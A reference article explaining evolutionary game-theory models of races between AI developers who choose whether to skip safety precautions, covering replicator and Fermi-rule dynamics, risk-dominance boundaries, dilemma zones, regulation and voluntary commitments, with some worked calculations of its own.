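# Evolutionary game models of AI races between faster and slower developers

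## What the models represent and how strategies spread

Evolutionary game models of AI races are mathematical models of competition between AI developers, which may represent companies or countries. Each developer can take safety precautions, which use resources, or skip them and move faster. Over time, developers copy the strategies that have worked best for others. Researchers use these models to work out whether safe or unsafe development becomes common, and how the answer changes when some developers advance faster than others.

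In most of these models, a developer plays SAFE or UNSAFE in each round of a race. SAFE costs c and moves the developer one step forward. UNSAFE costs nothing and moves it s steps, where the speed factor s is greater than 1. With s = 1.5, an UNSAFE developer covers in 100 rounds the distance that takes a SAFE developer 150. The first developer to complete W steps wins a prize B, and the developers share a smaller market income b in each round. A developer that always plays UNSAFE loses all its gains with probability p_r, the disaster risk. In each round, UNSAFE play is also detected with probability p_fo, in which case the developer earns nothing for that round.

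### Why modellers turned to evolutionary games

Little hard evidence exists about how real developers trade safety for speed. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) give this lack of data as their reason for modelling in *To regulate or not*, the paper that set out the field's baseline model. They cite the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that people can hardly predict a technology's impact until it is highly developed and widely adopted, when it may be late to regulate it. A model can show which outcomes follow from which assumptions about prizes, risks and speeds, but it cannot supply the missing data. The journal version, *To Regulate or Not* (2020), adds that a widespread belief in a race can have the same harmful consequences as a real one.

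In 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman used ordinary game theory to model teams that skimp on safety in order to be first to a very powerful AI. The teams in their model do not adapt over time, and Han and his co-authors wanted to add this. Evolutionary game theory suits the purpose because it replaces calculation with imitation. The theory dates from 1973, when John Maynard Smith and George R. Price formalised contests between animals (Han 2022, *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*). A successful strategy spreads in the biological version because its users leave more offspring, and in the social version because others adopt it.

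Developers who imitate do not have to solve the game, but they must be able to see how their rivals behave and how well they are doing. This fits poorly with the rest of the model, in which the market discovers UNSAFE conduct only with probability p_fo while imitators always know which rivals are UNSAFE. Real laboratories that cut corners would presumably hide it from both the market and their rivals.

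### From the 2019 agenda to the 2020 baseline

The programme began with a position paper, *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War* (Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, 2019), which argued that existing models of other disasters did not fit the AI case. In climate models, participants are reluctant to contribute to a shared target, and failure hurts them all. In an AI race, the winner gains at the expense of the others, and the danger falls more heavily on the team that ignored safety. Models of nuclear arms races did not fit either, because nuclear powers are generally not at direct risk from their own arsenals. In most of the later work, p_r is therefore a private risk that destroys only the unsafe developer's gains.

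The agenda proposed a baseline model to show which strategies emerge and how the number of teams, the perceived risk of disaster and unequal development capacities affect the race. It then proposed adding rewards, punishments and voluntary agreements to that baseline. A supplement contained an initial two-team model with three strategies. An *always safe* developer plays SAFE in every round, and an *always unsafe* developer plays UNSAFE in every round. A *conditionally safe* developer starts with SAFE, then copies its rival's previous move.

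Han and colleagues ran this model for 100 developers, with prizes of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 and speed factors of 1.5 and 3. The always unsafe strategy prevailed over a wider range of disaster risks as the prize or the speed factor rose. More surprisingly, the conditional strategy lacked the advantage that such reciprocators have against cheats in standard repeated games, where they lose only the opening round and then retaliate. In a race, the unsafe rival gets ahead in the opening round, and retaliating at equal speed never closes the gap.

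The 2020 baseline kept these three strategies and the same payoffs per round. It added a distinction between an early regime, in which the prize per round B/W is far larger than the round benefit b, and a late regime, in which it is far smaller. It also added a comparison between the strategy that spreads through copying and the one that would give developers the highest payoff if they all adopted it. Further versions cover races among more than two teams and disasters that also hurt the rivals of the developer that caused them.

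### Payoff as success, and the replicator equation

An evolutionary model tracks the share of a population that uses each strategy. A developer's payoff is its average earnings from races against the others, and higher payoffs attract more imitators. A strategy's payoff depends on how many others use it, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection. For example, UNSAFE play may be very profitable among SAFE rivals but much less so once everyone is UNSAFE.

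Suppose the prize is 10 and the disaster risk is 0.6. These numbers are invented, and the example leaves out the round benefit, the safety cost and the value of finishing sooner. Two always safe developers finish together and take 5 each. An always unsafe developer beats an always safe one and wins 10, but keeps it only 40 percent of the time, so its expected payoff is 4 and its rival gets 0. Two always unsafe developers tie, and each has an expected payoff of 40 percent of 5, which is 2.

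| Payoff to the developer in the row | against always safe | against always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| always safe | 5 | 0 |
| always unsafe | 4 | 2 |

For very large populations the standard tool is the replicator equation. If x_i is the share of developers that use strategy i, f_i is the average payoff of that strategy, and F is the average payoff in the whole population, then

dx_i/dt = x_i (f_i − F).

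A strategy grows when it earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less. With only two strategies, and x for the share that is always safe, the equation becomes

dx/dt = x (1 − x) (f_safe − f_unsafe).

In the example, an always safe developer earns 5x on average, and an always unsafe one earns 4x + 2(1 − x), or 2 + 2x. The two payoffs are equal when x is 2/3. At x = 1/2, safe developers earn 2.5 and unsafe ones earn 3, so the safe share falls at a rate of 0.125 per unit of time. The tipping point is x = 2/3, since the safe share falls if it starts below that value and rises if it starts above it.

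The equation cannot show which end state is more likely in the long run, because nothing in it can push a population back over the tipping point. It also treats the population as infinite, whereas AI developers might number a hundred, or five. Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, notes that finite systems call for methods that include chance.

### Copying in a finite population

The AI race models use a copying rule that Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, analysed under the name of pairwise comparison. At each step chance picks one developer, A, and a second one, B, as a possible model for it. A compares the two payoffs and adopts B's strategy with probability

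1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A))).

This is the Fermi function from statistical mechanics, and the rule is usually called the Fermi rule. The probability that A copies B is above one half if B earns more than A. If B earns less, it is below one half but never zero, so a developer will sometimes copy a rival that is doing worse. The selection strength β controls how often this happens. At β = 0, payoffs do not matter and A copies B with probability one half. As β grows, the rule approaches one in which A always copies a better performer and never a worse one.

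In a well-mixed population of 100 developers, every developer can meet and copy every other. If 50 are always safe and 50 are always unsafe, each safe developer has 49 safe rivals and 50 unsafe ones. With the payoffs above, its average payoff is 49 × 5 / 99, or 2.47. Each unsafe developer has 50 safe rivals and 49 unsafe ones, so its average payoff is (50 × 4 + 49 × 2) / 99, or 3.01. When a safe developer compares itself with an unsafe one, the difference is 0.54, and with β = 1 it switches with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−0.54)), about 63 percent.

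| Always safe developers, out of 100 | Average payoff, safe | Average payoff, unsafe | Chance that a safe developer copies an unsafe one, β = 0.1 | The same, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.96 | 2.40 | 54% | 81% |
| 50 | 2.47 | 3.01 | 51% | 63% |
| 80 | 3.99 | 3.62 | 49% | 41% |

Most steps leave the number of safe developers unchanged. In the half-and-half population, half of all comparisons are between developers that already share a strategy, and half of the rest end without a switch. At β = 1, the number of safe developers falls by one in about 16 percent of steps and rises by one in about 9 percent.

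The strength of selection depends on both β and the size of the payoffs, since multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by ten. The baseline paper mostly uses β = 0.1, but selection there is strong because a prize of 10,000 and a race of 100 rounds make the payoffs tens of units per round.

*Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010) shows that the Fermi rule does not reproduce the standard replicator equation, even when the population is so large that chance averages out. With two strategies, the equation's factor (f_safe − f_unsafe) becomes tanh(β(f_safe − f_unsafe)/2). The two expressions have the same sign and are zero at the same point, so the tipping point is the same and only the speed at which strategies spread differs.

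### Takeover by a newcomer, and the long run

Suppose now that all 100 developers are always safe and one of them switches to always unsafe, by error or as an experiment. Such a spontaneous change is a mutation. Copying continues until the newcomer's strategy has either disappeared or taken over the whole population, and the probability of takeover is the fixation probability, ρ. Write Δ(j) for the payoff lead of the newcomer's strategy when j developers use it, and D(i) for the sum Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(i). In a population of Z developers under the Fermi rule,

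ρ = 1 / (1 + e^(−βD(1)) + e^(−βD(2)) + … + e^(−βD(Z−1))).

If β is 0, every term is 1 and ρ is 1/Z. Copying is then random, so each developer's strategy is equally likely to be the one everyone ends up with.

In the example, a lone unsafe developer earns 4 while its safe rivals earn about 4.95, so unsafe play can spread only by chance until 33 developers are unsafe, after which the payoffs favour it. A lone safe developer in an unsafe population earns nothing, and the payoffs don't favour safe play until 68 developers are safe. With β = 0.1, a lone unsafe developer takes over the population about once in 200 attempts, and a lone safe developer about once in 41,000. Each copying decision is close to a coin toss, as the β = 0.1 column of the table shows, but small biases compound over a hundred steps into a roughly 200-fold difference between these odds.

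To turn takeovers into a long-run prediction, Han and colleagues assume that mutations are very rare. Each newcomer's fate is then settled before the next one appears, and the population is nearly always uniform. With three strategies there are three uniform states: all always safe, all always unsafe, all conditionally safe. The population jumps from state i to state j with probability

M(i→j) = ρ(i→j) / (n − 1),

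where n is the number of strategies and ρ(i→j) is the chance that a single newcomer with strategy j takes over a population with strategy i. The division by n − 1 is there because the newcomer is equally likely to bring any of the other strategies. A chain of such jumps has a *stationary distribution*, the share of time that the population spends in each state over a very long period. When one of these papers reports that "AU has a frequency of 90 percent", the number comes from this distribution (AU is the usual abbreviation for always unsafe).

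With the example's two strategies, the population would be all unsafe 99.5 percent of the time at β = 0.1 and 63 percent of the time at β = 0.01. These are long-run averages, and they don't show how long the population takes to reach them. If the population began all safe, about 200 unsafe newcomers would fail before one succeeded. That could take longer than any actual race if newcomers are rare. The starting point, which does not affect the stationary distribution, may therefore matter a good deal in a race that lasts a few years.

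Han and colleagues assume that mutation is rare for convenience, and they say so. The assumption fits worst when two strategies can coexist in a stable balance. According to *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008), a review of these methods, the time one strategy needs to take over in such games can grow exponentially with population size, so that in practice takeover never happens. Some later work drops the assumption. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) keep the Fermi rule but let developers mutate at rates of 2 or 5 percent, and mixed populations are then normal.

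### Risk dominance

A full stationary distribution usually needs a computer, but a much simpler test shows which of two strategies the process favours. Let Π(A, B) be the average payoff over a whole race of a developer with strategy A against one with strategy B. Strategy A is risk-dominant over B if a single A newcomer is more likely to take over a population of B than a single B newcomer is to take over a population of A. In a large population this holds, for any selection strength above zero, when

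Π(A, A) + Π(A, B) > Π(B, A) + Π(B, B).

Each side of the inequality is twice what a strategy earns in a population split evenly between A and B, so the test is which strategy earns more at that split. Equivalently, where there is a tipping point, A is risk-dominant if it needs less than half of the population to pass it. The inequality comes from the fixation formula, in which the ratio of the two takeover probabilities is approximately e raised to βZ/2 times the difference between the two sides. The sign of that difference therefore determines which takeover is more likely, and β and Z affect only how lopsided the odds are.

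In the example, the payoffs for the safe strategy add up to 5 + 0 = 5 and those for the unsafe strategy to 4 + 2 = 6. Always unsafe is risk-dominant because an unsafe developer earns 2 against another unsafe developer, while a safe one earns 0. Yet a population in which everyone is safe earns 5 per developer, and one in which everyone is unsafe earns 2. Han and colleagues call the range of risks and speeds where this conflict arises the dilemma zone, and this is where they see a case for regulation.

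### Three meanings of unequal speed

This framework assumes that developers differ only in strategy. But "faster" can mean different things in the AI race literature, and a result about one meaning may not hold for another.

In the baseline model, a developer is faster because it skips safety work. Any developer can gain the speed factor s in the next round by playing UNSAFE, and loses it by returning to SAFE. The formulas for two-developer races and the simulations on networks both model this kind of speed. For instance, *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) keeps the baseline speeds of 1 for SAFE play and s for UNSAFE play, but examines races in which developers no longer all meet one another. Its developers differ in whom they compete with, and none is faster than another at the same level of safety.

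A developer may also be faster by nature, because it has more money, computing power or talent. The base speed v represents this permanent advantage, and v = 2 means twice as fast at equal safety. If s is 1.5, a SAFE developer with v = 2 moves two steps per round, while an UNSAFE rival with v = 1 moves one and a half and is five steps behind after ten rounds. In 2019, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts remarked that a large team might play SAFE and still outpace a small team that plays UNSAFE. They conjectured that stronger teams would invest in safety to protect their winnings while weaker ones cut it to catch up, but left the matter to future models. Base speed also complicates the copying rule. A slow developer can adopt a fast rival's strategy but not its speed, so when it compares payoffs it may attribute to the rival's strategy a success that came from v. Only models that assign different base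 speeds to different developers can deal with this, and the baseline model gives them all the same one.

Being ahead or behind differs from being more or less able, since it describes the state of one race and can change from round to round. Two developers with identical abilities can be several steps apart merely because one of them played UNSAFE earlier. The three basic strategies do not depend on this gap. Even a conditionally safe developer responds only to its rival's last move. Experiments are better suited to studying how the gap affects behavior, because real participants can see the score and react to it.

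Fernández Domingos and Han paired people in a repeated race in which SAFE advanced a player by 1 step and UNSAFE by 1.5. Everyone had the same options, so no player had a base speed advantage. Players who had fallen behind tended to choose UNSAFE more often than players in the lead. This finding comes from exploratory analyses made after the researchers' two preregistered hypotheses failed, and the association between position and choice does not by itself establish a cause. The evolutionary model they built to interpret the data has four strategies, the basic three and one that opens with UNSAFE and then copies its rival. None of them depends on the distance between the players.

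## When skipping safety wins a short race

Han and colleagues used the 2020 baseline to ask when skipping safety to go faster spreads through a population of developers, and whether this leaves them better or worse off. In short races, both answers depend almost entirely on the speed factor s and the disaster risk p_r. They follow from two payoff tables, one for a single round and one for a whole race, and a few lines of algebra.

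### What a developer earns in one round

In each round the market is worth b, and the two developers divide it in proportion to their speeds.

| Payoff in one round to the developer in the row | against SAFE | against UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | b/2 − c | (1 − p_fo) b/(s + 1) + p_fo b − c |
| UNSAFE | (1 − p_fo) s b/(s + 1) | (1 − p_fo²) b/2 |

Two SAFE developers move equally fast, so each takes half of b and pays the safety cost c. An UNSAFE developer moves s times as fast as a SAFE one, so if nobody notices the missing safety work, it takes s/(s + 1) of b and the SAFE developer takes 1/(s + 1). With probability p_fo, customers find out and refuse the UNSAFE developer's product, and the SAFE developer takes all of b.

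The bottom right entry needs one more step. An UNSAFE developer earns something only if it escapes detection, which happens with probability 1 − p_fo. It then takes all of b if the market has caught its rival, and half of b if it hasn't:

(1 − p_fo) × [p_fo b + (1 − p_fo) b/2] = (1 − p_fo²) b/2.

Han and colleagues mostly use b = 4 and c = 1. With s = 1.5 and a detection probability of 0.5, a SAFE developer earns 1 per round against a SAFE rival and 1.8 against an UNSAFE one, while an UNSAFE developer earns 1.2 and 1.5 respectively. Without detection, the SAFE payoffs would be 1 and 0.6 and the UNSAFE payoffs 2.4 and 2, so skipping safety would earn more in every round, whatever the rival did. These payoffs are small compared with the usual prize of 10,000, which is worth 100 per round in a race of 100 rounds.

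### What a whole race is worth

π_SU is the round payoff of a SAFE developer against an UNSAFE one, and π_SS, π_US and π_UU are defined in the same way. The payoffs from a whole race, averaged over its rounds, are as follows.

| Average payoff per round to the developer in the row | against always safe | against always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| always safe | B/(2W) + π_SS | π_SU |
| always unsafe | (1 − p_r)(sB/W + π_US) | (1 − p_r)(sB/(2W) + π_UU) |

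Two always-safe developers finish together after W rounds and split the prize B, so each gets an average of B/(2W) per round from it. An always-safe developer never finishes first against an always-unsafe one, so it gets only its round income. If a disaster wipes out the winner, neither developer gets the prize in this model.

An always unsafe developer needs only W/s rounds to finish the race. If it wins alone, it earns B in that time, so its payoff per round is B divided by W/s, or sB/W. The prize is the same for a fast developer, but collecting 10,000 in 67 rounds instead of 100 gives a higher payoff per round. Two always unsafe developers tie, and each gets half that rate.

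The factor 1 − p_r applies to everything an always unsafe developer has earned, including its market income. Han and colleagues assume that a developer's risk is proportional to the share of rounds in which it skips safety, so a developer that skips it half the time faces a risk of half p_r, and only one that always skips it faces the full p_r.

In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), the race continues after each round with a constant probability, and W is the average number of rounds. The paper also drops detection from the round payoffs because the remaining parameters are enough to explain the results for short races.

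### The two boundaries

Developers are better off in a population that is all safe than in one that is all unsafe if

B/(2W) + π_SS > (1 − p_r)(sB/(2W) + π_UU).

Dividing both sides by B/(2W) gives

1 + 2Wπ_SS/B > (1 − p_r)(s + 2Wπ_UU/B).

In the early regime the prize per round is far larger than the market income, so the two fractions are close to zero. With the standard parameters they are 0.02 and 0.03. Without them the condition becomes 1 > s(1 − p_r), or

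p_r > 1 − 1/s.

An unsafe population earns s times as fast as a safe one but keeps only a share 1 − p_r of what it earns, so it does better as long as s(1 − p_r) > 1. The lower boundary is where s(1 − p_r) = 1.

Which strategy spreads is a separate matter, and the risk-dominance test answers it. Always safe passes the test if its payoffs against both strategies add up to more than those of always unsafe:

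B/(2W) + π_SS + π_SU > (1 − p_r)(sB/W + sB/(2W) + π_US + π_UU).

The two prize terms on the right add up to 3sB/(2W). Dropping the round payoffs again and dividing by B/(2W) leaves 1 > 3s(1 − p_r), or

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

This is the upper boundary. An always unsafe developer wins a whole prize from a safe rival and half a prize from an unsafe one, for a total of three halves. An always safe developer wins only the half it shares with another safe one, and the 3 is the ratio of these two totals.

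The short formulas leave out the round benefit, the safety cost and the detection probability. In a short race it makes almost no difference whether customers catch unsafe developers half of the time or never, because a developer that is caught loses a round's income but keeps its progress towards the prize. With every term included and the standard parameters, a calculation from the published payoffs gives a lower boundary of 0.33 and an upper boundary of 0.77, compared with 0.33 and 0.78 from the short formulas.

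The upper boundary is already 0.67 at s = 1.01, when skipping safety makes a developer one percent faster. A one percent lead is enough to win every race against a safe rival, and the winner takes everything, so a tiny speed advantage brings a very large payoff advantage.

### Three zones of risk

The boundaries divide the possible combinations of speed and risk into three zones. In the compliance zone, where risk is above 1 − 1/(3s), a safe population earns more than an unsafe one, and safe play spreads. In the innovation zone, where risk is below 1 − 1/s, an unsafe population earns more, and unsafe play spreads. In the dilemma zone between them, unsafe play spreads even though all developers would earn more if they were all safe.

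| Speed factor s | Lower boundary, 1 − 1/s | Upper boundary, 1 − 1/(3s) | Width of the dilemma zone, 2/(3s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.22 |

As s grows, unsafe play wins over a wider range of risks, up to 0.89 at s = 3. But the dilemma zone narrows, because its lower boundary rises faster than its upper one. Unsafe play therefore becomes more common while less of it counts as a dilemma. At s = 3 and a disaster risk of 0.6, for example, each always unsafe developer loses everything in six races out of ten, but the combination still falls in the innovation zone because 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, which is greater than 1.

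In the dilemma zone, an unsafe population earns s(1 − p_r) times as much as a safe one. This ratio is one third at the zone's upper boundary, so imitation can leave developers earning a third of what they would earn if they were all safe.

The payoffs also split the dilemma zone into two parts that need different remedies. Against a safe rival, always unsafe earns more than always safe if s(1 − p_r) is above one half, that is, if p_r is below 1 − 1/(2s), which is 0.67 at s = 1.5. At risks between 0.33 and 0.67, unsafe play earns more however many developers are safe, so a single defector can undo an agreement among safe developers. Between 0.67 and 0.78, a lone defector earns less than its safe rivals, so an industry that is already safe can resist a few defectors, though unsafe play is still more likely than safe play to take over in the long run.

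### What happens at risks of 0.6 and 0.9

Han and colleagues computed how often each of the three basic strategies occurs in the long run among 100 developers, with s = 1.5, c = 1, b = 4, W = 100, B = 10,000, a detection probability of 0.5 and a selection strength of 0.1. The always-unsafe strategy dominates at a risk of 0.6, in the dilemma zone, while the always-safe and conditionally safe strategies dominate at 0.9, in the compliance zone. With a detection probability of 0.1, the always-unsafe strategy prevails in short races at risks up to about 0.8, close to the predicted 0.78.

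The figures in the next table and the takeover odds after it come from putting the same parameters into the published payoffs. They show why the results are so lopsided.

| Average payoff per round | against always safe | against always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| always safe | 51 | 1.8 |
| always unsafe, disaster risk 0.6 | 60.5 | 30.6 |
| always unsafe, disaster risk 0.9 | 15.1 | 7.7 |

At a risk of 0.6, a developer that is always unsafe earns more than one that is always safe, whichever kind of rival it faces. A single unsafe developer takes over a population of 99 safe ones in about 64 percent of attempts, while a safe newcomer has practically no chance of taking over an unsafe population. The population is therefore unsafe practically all of the time, although each developer then earns 30.6 instead of the 51 it would earn if all were safe.

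At a risk of 0.9, the long-run frequency of always unsafe is practically zero. Always safe and conditionally safe each account for about half of the remaining time, because they behave identically when they meet and only chance decides between them. But always unsafe is hard to replace once everyone has adopted it. A lone safe developer earns 1.8 while its unsafe rivals earn about 7.7, and the payoffs don't favour safe play until 16 of the 100 developers are safe. A safe newcomer takes over roughly once in a thousand attempts. So even in the compliance zone, an industry that began by skipping safety could continue to do so for a long time, although each developer earns less than a sixth of what it would earn if all were safe.

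### The argument against regulating everywhere

In a short race, Han and colleagues see a case for regulation only in the dilemma zone. Enforcing safety would change nothing in the compliance zone, where developers already play safe, and could reduce welfare in the innovation zone by suppressing profitable risk-taking. Writing for general readers, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2022) warned against one rule for all AI races and said the races due to end soonest are the most important to regulate.

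*Mediating artificial intelligence developments* adds a developer that always plays SAFE and punishes a rival that has just played UNSAFE. The punishment slows the rival by a fixed amount and also slows the punisher, as when a company spends effort on reporting a competitor or gives up a useful collaboration with it. If both lose at least s in speed, neither finishes the race or wins the prize. Only races between developers of the same type then bring a prize, so the comparison is between B/(2W) for two safe developers and (1 − p_r)sB/(2W) for two unsafe ones. The safe strategy is risk-dominant whenever p_r exceeds 1 − 1/s. This moves the upper boundary of the dilemma zone down to the lower one, so the zone disappears.

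This is an extreme case, in which the punishers sacrifice their own progress, but milder punishment can work too. In the innovation zone, however, punishment that slows the punisher a little and the punished developer a lot also suppresses unsafe play at low risks, where developers would have earned more by taking them. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) state in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* that unsafe behaviour in this zone should not be punished, because it benefits social welfare. A regulator would have to know both s and p_r in advance to tell the zones apart, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that the Collingridge dilemma makes this difficult.

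One proposed solution is to let two developers pledge before a race to play SAFE throughout. If one breaks the pledge, either its honest partner or an outside institution punishes it. A developer that refuses to pledge may skip safety without penalty. In the model, this brings more safe play in the dilemma zone than punishment alone, and it does not reduce unsafe play in the innovation zone. The regulator no longer needs to estimate the risk, because each developer decides whether to pledge.

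### Whose welfare the lower boundary measures

This all depends on the claim that unsafe play in the innovation zone is "collectively preferred". The collective is the model's population, which consists only of developers, and Han and colleagues define social welfare as the average benefit across it. They write that AI development should benefit developers and interested users, but the inequality that sets the lower boundary includes only developers' payoffs. A disaster enters it as the developer's lost earnings, so a disaster that bankrupts a company counts the same whether or not it also injures a million people.

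*Mediating artificial intelligence developments* suggests that its model also fits drug development and the race for a Covid-19 vaccine, where firms might cut corners in clinical trials to be first to market. If such a firm sells a harmful vaccine, the model's payoffs include the firm's lost profits but leave out the harm to patients.

Han and colleagues treat the risk as private because they hold that it falls more on individual developers or users than on everyone. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) makes a weaker claim, that many of the most severe risks may fall first and most directly on developers and their immediate users. That may be true of many failures, but users are not developers, and harm that falls on developers first can still reach other people. An extension of the baseline lets a disaster damage the rival as well, but the rival is another developer,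 so the model still leaves out harm to anyone else.

A small addition to the model shows how much depends on this. The formula and the figures below are a calculation from the published payoffs, not a result from the papers. Let each developer's success be worth some amount to everyone, public included, and let a disaster destroy that amount and also do harm h times as large to people outside the race. For each unit that a safe population produces, an unsafe one now produces s(1 − p_r − h p_r). Safe play is better for everyone taken together if

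p_r > (1 − 1/s)/(1 + h).

With h = 0 this is the lower boundary of the baseline. Any outside harm lowers it.

| Harm to others, as a multiple of the gains (h) | s = 1.25 | s = 1.5 | s = 2 | s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.045 | 0.061 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.007 |

If a disaster does ten times as much damage to others as a success is worth, unsafe play at s = 1.5 is better for everyone only when the disaster risk is below 3 percent. The upper boundary of the dilemma zone stays at 78 percent, because developers copy whatever earns them more, and harm to others does not change their earnings unless the law makes them pay for it. Nearly all of the innovation zone therefore becomes part of the dilemma zone.

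Outside harm also changes how speed affects the size of the dilemma zone. The zone narrows as s rises only while the outside harm is less than twice the gains, and above that it widens. At h = 10, its width grows from 0.72 at s = 1.25 to 0.83 at s = 3. The earlier table's reassuring result, that faster corner-cutting leaves less to regulate, therefore holds only when disasters mostly harm the developers themselves.

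The lower boundary also depends on valuing speed itself. If the payoffs were totals for a race instead of rates per round, two always safe developers would get B/2 each and two always unsafe ones (1 − p_r)B/2 each. Safe play would then be better at any risk above zero, and the innovation zone would not exist. Earlier arrival can benefit the public as well as the developer, as with a cure for a common disease. But the model gives a technology that arrives 1.5 times as fast exactly 1.5 times the value, and the public may gain much less than that from getting some technologies sooner.

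The case for welcoming unsafe play holds only for risks that developers bear themselves, such as a start-up that skips internal checks and may lose its investors' money on a product that doesn't work, and only if speed is worth what the model assumes. For disasters that reach other people, a low p_r does not show that regulation would reduce welfare, because that also depends on h, which the model leaves out. Harm to others also makes voluntary commitments less appealing. They spare the regulator from estimating p_r by letting developers decline to pledge, but the developers who decline may be the ones whose failures would hurt others most. The case for intervention in the dilemma zone gets stronger, because developers there already do worse than they could, even without counting harm to others.

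Some evolutionary models outside the race literature include the people who use AI. In *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), users, AI creators and regulators form three populations, and users who distrust a system can decline to adopt it. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) has a similar setup, in which a user of unsafe AI receives ε times the normal benefit. Because ε can be negative, an unsafe product can leave users worse off than having none. *Trust or Check?* (2026) follows users and creators through repeated dealings and finds that, without the right incentives, companies can shift growing risks onto their users. In the models with regulators, creators skip safety because it saves them money. Redrawing the lower boundary for a race would require a model in which skipping safety also saves them time.

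## How the timing of the prize changes the effect of speed

The boundaries for a short race leave out market income, because a prize worth 100 per round is much larger than a market worth 4. In a longer race, the same prize is spread over more rounds, and market income starts to determine which strategy earns more. Han and colleagues therefore treat the time-scale of the race as crucial, along with the risk of disaster and the chance of being caught.

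### The boundaries for a race of any length

The inequalities behind the short formulas hold for every W if no term is dropped. A safe population earns more than an unsafe one if

p_r > 1 − (B + 2Wπ_SS) / (sB + 2Wπ_UU).

This is the collective boundary. Always safe is risk-dominant over always unsafe if

p_r > 1 − (B + 2W(π_SS + π_SU)) / (3sB + 2W(π_US + π_UU)).

With b = 4, c = 1, B = 10,000, s = 1.5 and a detection probability of 0.1, a SAFE developer earns 1 per round against a SAFE rival and 0.84 against an UNSAFE one. An UNSAFE developer earns 2.16 against a SAFE rival and 1.98 against an UNSAFE one. Substituting these values into the two inequalities gives the following boundaries.

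| Race length W | Prize per round, B/W | Collective boundary | Risk-dominance boundary of always safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.56 |

The collective boundary rises because the source of the unsafe population's advantage changes. In a short race it collects the prize 1.5 times as fast. In a very long race the prize hardly counts, and the advantage is the safety cost that unsafe developers save: each earns 1.98 per round instead of 1. As W grows without limit, the collective boundary approaches

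1 − (b − 2c) / (b(1 − p_fo²)),

which no longer contains the speed factor. The safety cost, which made almost no difference in a short race, now largely determines the result. At c = 0.2 the limit would be 0.09 instead of 0.49.

The other boundary falls because a lone unsafe developer no longer gets its biggest gain, the whole prize. It still takes a larger share of the market than its safe rivals, but that is worth about one unit per round instead of a hundred.

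Whether a race is "early" or "late" therefore depends on how B/W compares with b, not on the date. With these parameters, the two are equal at 2,500 rounds. A prize of 100 million in a race of a million rounds is also worth 100 per round, so it gives the same boundaries as the first row of the table. A technology decades away can still produce an early-regime race if the prize is large enough.

### What a conditionally safe developer earns

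A conditionally safe developer never sees an UNSAFE move to copy when its rival is always safe or also conditionally safe. It therefore plays SAFE in every round and earns B/(2W) + π_SS per round, as an always safe developer would.

Against an always unsafe rival the race lasts W/s rounds. The conditionally safe developer plays SAFE in the first and UNSAFE in all the others. Han and colleagues give its average payoff as

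(s/W) × [π_SU + (W/s − 1) π_UU].

The formula has no prize term, because copying never makes up the s − 1 steps lost in the first round. The always unsafe developer wins the prize alone and earns

(1 − p_r) × {sB/W + (s/W) × [π_US + (W/s − 1) π_UU]}.

In a race of 100 rounds, copying raises the safe developer's income against an unsafe rival from 0.84 to 1.96 per round, which is still far below the 51 that two safe developers each earn when they share the prize. The risk-dominance boundary moves only from 0.774 to 0.769. In their paper on rewards and punishments, Han and colleagues likewise report that a conditional strategy neither changes the dynamics nor leads to more safe play.

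In a race of a million rounds the same improvement is decisive. Copying raises the developer's income against an unsafe rival from 0.84 to 1.98, while a safe pair earns about 1 each. The boundary falls from 0.56 to 0.25. In the limit of an infinitely long race it is

p_r > ½ × (1 − π_SS/π_UU),

which is exactly half the collective boundary.

Retaliation only slightly reduces the unsafe rival's income before any disaster, from 2.16 to 1.98 per round. The conditionally safe strategy does well mainly because it stops losing market share. With W = 1,000,000, a disaster risk of 0.4, 100 developers and a selection strength of 0.1, a population with only the always safe and always unsafe strategies is unsafe about 96 percent of the time. Adding the conditionally safe strategy lowers this to about 13 percent. Both percentages are calculations from the published payoffs.

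### A missing risk in the conditional payoff

In the model, a developer's disaster risk grows in proportion to the share of rounds in which it skips safety. A conditionally safe developer that meets an unsafe one skips safety in every round but the first, yet its formula contains no disaster risk. In a race of a million rounds, the two behave almost identically, but only the always unsafe developer risks losing everything, with probability p_r.

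Applying the rule to both developers multiplies the conditionally safe payoff by 1 − p_r(1 − s/W). The next table shows how this changes the boundary above which the conditional strategy is risk-dominant over always unsafe. The last two columns were calculated for this reference.

| Race length W | Always safe | Conditionally safe, published payoff | Conditionally safe, with its own disaster risk |
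|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| 10,000 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The omission is harmless in a short race because the affected payoff is tiny compared with the prize. In a long race, it accounts for nearly all of the difference between copying and always playing SAFE. At a disaster risk of 0.4, correcting the payoff raises the unsafe share of the million-round race from 13 percent to about 73 percent.

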